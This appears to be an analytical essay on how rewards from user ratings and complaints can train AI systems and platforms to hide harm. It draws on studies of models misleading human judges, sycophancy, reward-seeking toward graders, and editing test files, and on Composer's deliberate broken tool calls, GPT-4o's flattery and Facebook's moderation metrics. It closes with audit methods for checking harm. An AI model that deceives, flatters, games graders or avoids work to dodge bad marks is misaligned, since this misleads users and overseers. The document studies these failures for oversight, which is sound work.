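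Wen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing their models on real people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. For the questions, they used a specific reward model based on ratings of similar answers and a general one based on people's votes in a public comparison of chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing two very simple tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

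Experienced readers and programming students then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from a model before or after this training. The judges earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
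| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate after training, but people approved of their answers more often. Each question had only two possible answers, and when the models had been trained with the specific reward model, the human judges were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

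The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to spot.

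The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Hardly anyone could read a passage of several thousand words in three minutes, so they judged answers on only part of the evidence. More time would probably have helped, but many people who rate chatbots in everyday use spend even less. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

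### What real users rewarded

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used reactions from users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction, but only about one reply in a thousand receives one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to chatbots trained with no, moderate or high weight on hearts.

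| Result | No weight | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | Down 4% | Down 16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell. The chatbot trained with a high weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in a few cases said goodbye at every turn. Both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without them. This apparent disengagement arose because farewells attracted praise, not because shorter conversations drew fewer complaints.

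The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely reward. Training on hearts alone would therefore encourage the chatbot to give in to users. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

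Unwanted goodbyes are much less serious than encouraging drug use. Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones, but Han and colleagues also limited the weight of hearts and rewarded safety and helpfulness at the same time. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be especially dependent on the chatbot. Average scores and reaction rates would not show whether the chatbot had started to give a small group of these users worse advice.

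*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbot development for a commercial service, describes similar problems. Users often give a thumbs up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so a reward model trained on this feedback scores long answers above useful questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange compliments, which encourages the kind of flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The developers decided not to train directly on these signals and use them only as additional scores when ranking possible answers.

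### Ratings after the outcome

Ratings given right after a conversation also reward optimism about things the user cannot check yet. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training small Llama models for immediate user satisfaction led them to make positive claims that were false or had no basis more often. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was negative.

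In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues tested whether later ratings would help. In their main setting, a chatbot in an online shop could see the details of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The outcome scored −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked a feature they needed, and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid. Someone who paid $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 would score 0.8.

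Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out. Language models supplied the ratings for training, but 200 people took part in the final comparison.

| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
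| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers at first rated the two chatbots almost equally, although those who used the one trained on immediate ratings would have done better, on average, if they had bought nothing. A customer's first rating was significantly linked to the outcome only with the chatbot trained on later ratings. That training had therefore also made customers' immediate ratings more informative.

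The method works because a chatbot can raise a customer's hopes but cannot change what the product does. If the simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the chatbot's own world model generates the simulation, because any errors in the simulation do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

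Users could still fail to notice some harm. In the study with human customers, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not give a lower rating to a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant that discouraged people from travelling could avoid bad ratings in the same way, unless the simulation also showed users the trip they had missed.

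### Habit or anticipation

Like the department's lenient graders, a chatbot could behave in all these ways out of habit, without anticipating anyone's rating. When oversight changes, a model that anticipates ratings may change its behaviour as soon as it believes the overseer wants something else, while a model acting only from habit will need more training.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes AI agents that carry on after a failed download or a missing file as if nothing had gone wrong. It suggests two possible causes, neither of which involves an aim to deceive: training favours answers that look complete, and a model may treat an error message as a minor problem because it is just a line of text. The booking assistant's lies could have similar causes.

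Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own misleading models. Those models may not have represented their answers as deceptive, or the method may have looked for the wrong signs.

The models' written reasoning looks more like strategy. Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning privately before replying. One simulated user, three days into giving up methamphetamine, asked whether a small dose would help him get through the working week. When notes about him described him as too dependent on the chatbot, its reasoning included the aim of keeping him coming back, and it told him to take the drug. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress,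 it warned him against a relapse.

However, the instructions told the chatbot to keep looking for deeper motives, which may have led it to invent some. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The chatbot still recommended it in 19 of 20 replies, and in one of them it misread the notes as saying that he would die without it. It seems more likely that the chatbot recommended the drug out of habit and then looked for a justification than that it planned its advice from the facts.

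Howe and Carroll (2025) found the same pattern in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained a small model to prefer certain answers and then told it to follow principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model increasingly twisted the principles to support the answers that had earned rewards. Written reasons are therefore weak evidence of what caused a decision, whether they sound kind or calculating.

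### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change a model's beliefs about what earns a reward without rewarding it for any new behaviour. If the model then acts differently, habit alone cannot explain the change.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. The overseer was a grader, an automated system that scores a model's work, rather than a person who might complain.

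The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never showed an AI system acting on the preferences, so the copies had no examples of that behaviour to imitate. The preferences had to conflict because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too, and follow it to please them.

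Most of the preferences concerned trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader than earlier ones did, though the increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders, so training had not simply made it more responsive to whatever it read in the documents.

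Højmark and colleagues then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies believed that the grader wanted the task finished and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, while others believed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
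|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model must have used what it had learned about the grader, because a fixed habit of finishing tasks cannot explain the 78-point gap. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, which would make sense if it already expected the grader to score mainly on whether tasks were finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

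In one transcript, the late version wrote that OpenAI's leaders regarded a broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how common such reasoning is. In separate tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed some cases.

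Learning to cheat can strengthen the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something more general than how to edit them.

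Habit and anticipation can also work together. Working out what the grader will reward helps in many different tasks, so reinforcement learning may strengthen it like any other habit. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right party. But a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks, which they attribute to weaknesses in that model's training.

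Unlike a grader, which scores everything it receives, a user can complain only about what they notice. Researchers could test for complaint avoidance directly by convincing a trained booking assistant that its users can see the booking system, then checking whether it starts to admit errors.

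## Deployed AI products and online platforms

Some companies already train products on the reactions of real users. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with Composer, an agent that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests the new version and releases it, all in about five hours. Cursor published this account in March 2026, according to AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026).

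Developers usually train coding agents in simulated sessions, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The main doubt about the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments was also whether they behaved like real people. Training with real users removes that doubt, but it exposes paying customers to any bad habit the model learns.

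### Two ways for a coding agent to avoid a bad mark

Composer calls tools, such as a command that opens a file, and sometimes it writes a call that doesn't work. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt could earn.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick and broke the calls deliberately, but training could have produced the habit without any insight. Suppose that on a hard task Composer makes a proper attempt 95 times in 100 and a broken call 5 times. Nearly all the proper attempts fail, so each round of training halves their weight. The weight of the broken calls stays at 5 because Cursor discarded those examples. After three rounds the weights are about 12 and 5, so broken calls have risen from 5%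 of responses to about 30%.

Users may well have been annoyed by the broken calls, but their annoyance never entered the data, a failure at the recording step of the complaint product. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward on code it didn't write. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and loses 1 if not. If there is a 40% chance that the user will keep it, the edit is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, while a question is worth 0. Putting off edits in this way is disengagement, as when Los Angeles police officers drove past problems.

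Clarifying questions are harder to judge than broken tool calls because a vague request often warrants one. But because of a quirk in Cursor's reward function, which Jackson and colleagues do not explain, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

### What the reported gains measure

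Cursor also reports that this kind of training improved Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users received different versions of the product. Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

A model that avoids risky edits could also improve the first of these figures. Suppose Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep half, for a total of 82 out of 100. If Composer replaces ten of the risky edits with questions, users keep 77 out of 90, or about 86%. The rate goes up, but users get five fewer edits that they wanted. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's result, and a company that also tracks how often the model edits would probably notice the drop.

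### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with real users than in a simulation, but also harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so every attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

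This is plausible for broken calls and needless questions, which users run into immediately. But unforgiving users were not enough in either case. Cursor had discarded the examples that would have penalised broken calls, and it discovered the fall in editing through its own monitoring.

Jackson and colleagues also note that their argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. In practice it captures what users react to, usually within an hour of an edit. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other customers' data. The programmer keeps the code and doesn't complain, so it is recorded as a success in the training data. The leak may come to light a year later, and the people it harms may never have heard of Cursor. Cursor gets no bug report, and training has made similar code slightly more likely. This worry is realistic, since Wen and colleagues'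 models learned to write faulty programs that people approved of.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That should expose some mistakes that users miss when they react quickly, though probably not the leak. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could learn a team's conventions from its reactions but could also learn what the team never checks.

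Simulated training needs supervision too. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a later model whose main reinforcement learning took place in simulated sessions. The team watched for unexpected behaviour and found, for example, that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. They added rewards when needed to correct such habits.

Penalties for broken tool calls also have less effect as sessions get longer. In its account of Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that one bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards the action it would have taken with the hint.

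### The GPT-4o update

Composer's users were programmers who could often check its work, whereas many of ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million a week in April 2025, asked it for personal advice. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

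The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An added reward can have this effect even if the main one stays the same. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. The candid answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but the flattering one scores higher when the two rewards are added, 15 to 12.

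| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

At 20%, training still favours candour. At 40% it favours flattery, although the main reward still prefers the candid answer as strongly as before.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the model's sycophancy before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

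The A/B test could hardly have settled the question. It relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs up would do well on it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanked everyone who had "spoken up". Open criticism therefore seems to have helped after ratings of individual answers had misled the company. But flattery is easy to recognise once people compare examples. If the update had made the model worse only for a few vulnerable users, as happened in Williams and colleagues' simulations, the public might not have noticed within three days, or at all.

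OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not an experimental result. The company had changed several things at once, and neither statement reports a test that removed only the new reward. The episode is good evidence that users in a test can approve of a model whose behaviour the developer considers harmful, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the main cause.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Later ratings did help in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, where customers found out what they had bought. But a user who depends on a flattering chatbot may never find out what they are getting, and may stay satisfied for years. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when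 A/B tests look good. It made these promises in the days after the rollback, so they do not show how it trains its models now.

Other developers have differed in how much they rely on users' reactions for training. Meta's researchers balanced Love reactions with other rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* did not train directly on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, whereas Cursor based its rapid retraining on users' reactions.

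### Facebook's complaint queue

Composer and GPT-4o adapted to rewards their developers set. In Facebook's case, the agent was the company itself. Its users report posts they believe break the rules, and the public, advertisers and governments judge the company partly by the statistics it publishes about its response.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents, including an August 2019 note about the cost of policing hate speech. *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team* (Aryan, Mukul and Singh) reports that the company was spending over $2 million a week on reviewing such content. Nearly three-quarters of that went on posts that users or other outsiders had already flagged, and at most 25% of those reports led to any action. The note's author considered saving money by reviewing fewer user reports, fewer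 posts found by Facebook's own systems, and fewer appeals. *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* (Thalen) adds that the suggestions included ignoring "benign" reports and "adding friction to the appeals process".

At least three in four reports led to no action, so there was a reasonable case for reading fewer of them and giving reviewers more time for worse posts. But the reports that did lead to action were in the same queue, and a filter that removes weak reports will also remove some of those.

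A Facebook spokesperson denied that the note advocated budget cuts or that the company had made any, and said the hours its teams spent on hate speech had increased every year. The time spent on complaints could still have fallen if the company moved people to other work on hate speech.

In October 2021, a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reported that in 2019 Facebook reduced the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that lowered the number of complaints. A Financial Times article carried by the NZ Herald likewise reported that the company had made it harder to report hate speech and to appeal. In Afghanistan, where Facebook had 5 million users, even the pages explaining how to report hate speech were badly translated. The poor translation was more likely neglect than strategy, but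 it would still have kept complaints down.

### How fewer complaints can flatter a detection system

The Journal also reported that these changes made Facebook's AI look more successful in its public statistics than it was. One of those statistics was the proactive rate, the share of removed posts that Facebook found before anyone reported them. Suppose its systems find 800 posts for removal, and reviewers remove another 200 after complaints, so the proactive rate is 80%. If the company then stops acting on three-quarters of the complaints it used to act on, reviewers remove only 50 posts, and the rate rises to about 94% even though the systems find no more posts than before.

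| Posts removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Facebook's systems | 800 | 800 |
| Found through complaints | 200 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 |
| Proactive rate | 80% | 94% |

The systems are no better than before and more hate speech stays online, but the rate has improved by 14 points.

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech, the share of removed posts that it found before users reported them, rose from 23.6% when first published to over 97% in 2021. Neglecting complaints can raise this rate, but it cannot plausibly explain the whole increase. If detection had not improved, Facebook would have had to stop removing 99% of the posts it used to remove after complaints. Its systems must have become much better at finding hate speech, though the rate does not show how much they still missed.

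In March 2021, a team of Facebook employees estimated that the company's systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform, according to the Wall Street Journal. This is compatible with a proactive rate of 97%, because that rate is the share of removed posts that Facebook found before users reported them.

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked people to judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 5 views in every 10,000. Rosen explained that Facebook removes a post automatically only when it is very confident that the post is hate speech, and shows doubtful posts to fewer people,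 an effect that counting removals alone would miss. ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* notes that the reply did not address the claim that Facebook had turned to AI to save money.

Prevalence is a much better measure than the number of complaints or the proactive rate. Meta estimates it by labelling samples of content, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), so it works like an audit and does not depend on complaints. It can therefore detect some harm that nobody reports. The Daily Maverick, which also covered the leaked records, reported that repeat hate-speech offenders often joined groups of like-minded people, who rarely reported them. A post in such a group may draw no complaints, but its views still count towards prevalence.

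However, prevalence is an average over everything that all users see. At a prevalence of 5 in 10,000, someone who views 200 posts a day would see one piece of hate speech every ten days on average. But most users may see almost none, while members of a targeted group see it daily. The company also writes the rules its reviewers use to label hate speech.

### Waiting for users to report

In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, chose to rely more on complaints. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that Meta would act on less severe ones only after somebody reported a post. The filters had been removing too many harmless posts, but Zuckerberg acknowledged that the change meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

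The old system made many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, and reports that the company had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. By August, Meta put the reduction at more than 75%.

EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, down 54% from 7.4 million a year earlier. If two in ten of the earlier removals had been mistakes, eliminating those mistakes would have reduced removals by only 20%, less than half of the drop. The error rate for hateful conduct may have been higher than average, and people may have posted less of it. But Meta had probably also stopped removing many posts that its old rules and filters would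 have correctly caught.

Meta's reports since then describe prevalence as steady, with a few exceptions. One of these, violent and graphic content on Facebook, has appeared in every report.

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
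| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| End of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Each report compares the latest figure with a recent one, so none mentions that the published figure has roughly tripled since before the change. Actual exposure may not have tripled. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that period's rise largely to how reviewers label samples, which would mean the earlier figures were too low. But in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed an earlier rise to its own efforts to reduce mistaken removals, and said it had since taken steps to limit the damage.

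Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would use AI tools to help estimate prevalence in its next reports, so the measurement may have changed again. Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram are correct.

### When the rules change along with the figures

Prevalence covers only content that breaks the rules, and Meta relaxed some of its rules in January 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that the new hate-speech policy allows some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. For example, if 6 in every 10,000 views are of content that breaks the old rules, and the new rules permit the content in 2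 of those views, prevalence falls to 4 although people see the same content as before. If weaker enforcement then adds 2 views of content that is still banned, prevalence returns to 6, even though 8 views are now of content that would have broken the old rules.

This may help explain a dispute from June 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). The report focused on abuse of American elected officials (Ynetnews, *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*). Meta answered that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" (The Star, 2026, *Watchdog*).

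Both could be right even without the change in rules. Suppose comments about politicians make up one in every thousand views on Facebook, and the share of those comments that are abusive rises from 1% to 4%. Overall prevalence would rise by only 0.003 percentage points, too little to show up in figures that Meta rounds to the nearest 0.01 points, but the politicians would notice much more abuse.

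### Making complaints easier

A company that waits for complaints needs people to be able to make them and somebody to read them, and neither was certain at Facebook. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), some users who reported a post as late as June 2023 received a message that Facebook had too many reports to review theirs. Its automated tools had judged those reports low-risk.

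In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram had broken EU law by making illegal content too hard to report. It found that Meta appeared to use "dark patterns", or deceptive designs, that could be "confusing and dissuading" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*). According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), reporting took between 11 and 20 clicks, and some messages suggested consulting a lawyer first.

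If one person in ten gave up at each click, 81% would complete a two-click report, 31% an 11-click report and 12% a 20-click report. Meta has agreed to provide a two-click route to its reporting tools and to remove the discouraging messages. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made these commitments legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Reports will probably increase once Meta carries them out, even if the amount of illegal content does not.

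The Commission's case concerned reports of illegal content, not the less severe rule violations that Meta decided in January 2025 to leave to users to report. The Commission also did not need to show why Meta designed the process this way. Long forms can discourage careless reports as well as valid ones, and a company may ask for legal details because it wants the information.

### What companies choose to disclose

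Cursor and OpenAI both disclosed embarrassing mistakes, which is a good reason to believe the mistakes happened. Their accounts are much less useful for estimating how common such problems are, because both companies described behaviour they had noticed and corrected. A model that hid its failures well enough would not appear in either account. Cursor also chose which results to report from its A/B test.

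Someone other than the company selects which documents to leak, and that selection can also mislead. Rosen objected that people were using data from the leaked documents to create a false narrative. An internal note can show what an employee proposed without showing what the company did, as in the dispute over the 2019 cost note. The documents are still useful because employees wrote them for colleagues, not the public, and were less impressed by the AI than Facebook's published figures might suggest.

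Companies also choose which measure to emphasise. Rosen explained in 2021 why the proactive rate does not measure missed content, but Meta's March 2026 report highlights that the company removed 92% of 159 million scam adverts before anyone reported them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* presents an 80% fall in user reports of high-profile impersonation as a success for its AI. It may well be one, since removing impostors early leaves fewer for users to report, but confirming this would require a separate count of impostors.

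An outside auditor can check such counts. In 2021 Facebook committed to an audit of its metrics by the accounting firm EY. The audit could establish whether the company measures what it claims to measure, but not whether its definition of hate speech is good. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, complained in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the January 2025 changes "hastily". Meta had published nothing about whether it first examined their effect on human rights.

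Independent researchers could apply one fixed definition of hate speech before and after a rule change, but they need data from the platform. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, and it also criticised Meta's reporting tools (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The commitments Meta made in November 2026 deal with reports and appeals.

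## How to check whether fewer complaints mean less harm

Anyone who can examine an agent's cases, whether a regulator, an outside researcher or the company itself, can use evidence that does not come from complainants to check whether a fall in complaints means less harm. A random audit is the best place to start. The other checks are meant to find harm that the audit could miss and to explain why complaints fell.

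### Compare complaints with a random audit

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a year, and complaints fall from 100 in the first year to 60 in the second. Each year an auditor examines 400 randomly chosen cases, and finds 40 harmful ones in the first year and 44 in the second. The harm rate in the sample has risen from 10% to 11%.

Chance affects which cases end up in each sample, so the true change could be different. The standard error of the difference is

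√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 400) ≈ 0.0217

or 2.17 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 4.2 points, so it runs from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 5.2. If harm had fallen by 40%, the rate would have dropped by 4 points, from 10% to 6%, which is outside the interval. The 10% is itself an estimate, so it is safer to calculate an interval for the ratio of the two rates. That interval runs from a 27% fall to a 65% rise, and also excludes a 40% fall.

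The audits rule out a drop in harm as large as the drop in complaints, but they do not show that harm rose. Scaled up to all 10,000 cases, they suggest about 1,000 harmful cases in the first year and 1,100 in the second. Complaints fell from one for every 10 harmful cases to one for every 18.

The sample must include decisions that nobody contested, especially approvals, because that is where an official who gives in to avoid complaints makes mistakes.

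Two audits of 400 cases each are barely enough even here, because they would have only about a 55% chance of detecting a real fall in harm from 10% to 6%. Detecting a fall in rarer harms would take far larger samples.

| Harm rate before | Harm rate after a 40% fall | Cases in each audit for an 80% chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | About 720 |
| 1% | 0.6% | About 7,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | About 78,000 |

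If an audit of 400 cases finds no harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 7,500 harmful conversations per million.

Some of the harms that worry AI developers are so rare that a random sample of conversations can easily miss them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that the user was the target of a conspiracy. A random sample of 400 conversations would have at least a two-thirds chance of containing no such conversations.

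An auditor can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose harm occurs in 0.1% of all conversations, and nine-tenths of those harmful conversations are among the 5% that mention medication. The rate of harm in conversations that mention medication is then 1.8%, and sampling about 4,300 of them per audit would give an 80% chance of detecting a 40% fall in that rate. The auditor would still need to sample the other conversations, in case the harm moved there.

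### Watch how much the agent does

The audit measures harm per case, so it cannot reveal disengagement. Suppose the agent in the example handled only 6,000 cases in the second year. Complaints would have stayed at 1% of cases, falling from 100 to 60 only because the agent did less. Harm in the cases it handled would have fallen too, from about 1,000 cases to 660, but the agent would have left 4,000 cases untouched. Some people in those cases may have suffered from the neglect, like the victims of crimes that Los Angeles officers drove past.

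An auditor should sample from everything people asked for or needed, including requests the agent refused, redirected or left waiting. For a chatbot, this includes refusals, clarifying questions and conversations it cut short.

A rise in complaints should also be compared with usage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends adjusting counts of AI incidents for how widely people use the systems, because heavier use or greater media interest can raise a count even if the systems are no more harmful. Developers should have the usage figures they need for this. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring of AI systems after release draws on usage data as well as incident reports.

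The total number of cases can stay steady while the mix changes. An agent that replaces 1,000 difficult cases with 1,000 easy ones will appear as busy as before, so the principal should count cases by type, using categories the agent does not assign.

### Compare groups

An overall harm rate can also stay steady while harm moves from one group to another. Suppose 300 of the 400 cases audited each year involve people who complain readily, and the other 100 involve people who seldom complain.

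| Harmful cases in the audit | People who complain readily | People who seldom complain |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 of 300 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Second year | 16 of 300 (5%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

The totals are still 40 and 44. If the first group complains in 13% of harmful cases and the second in 1%, the expected number of complaints falls from 100 to 59, almost exactly as in the example. The agent now treats people who complain better, but the others are nearly three times as likely to suffer harm as before.

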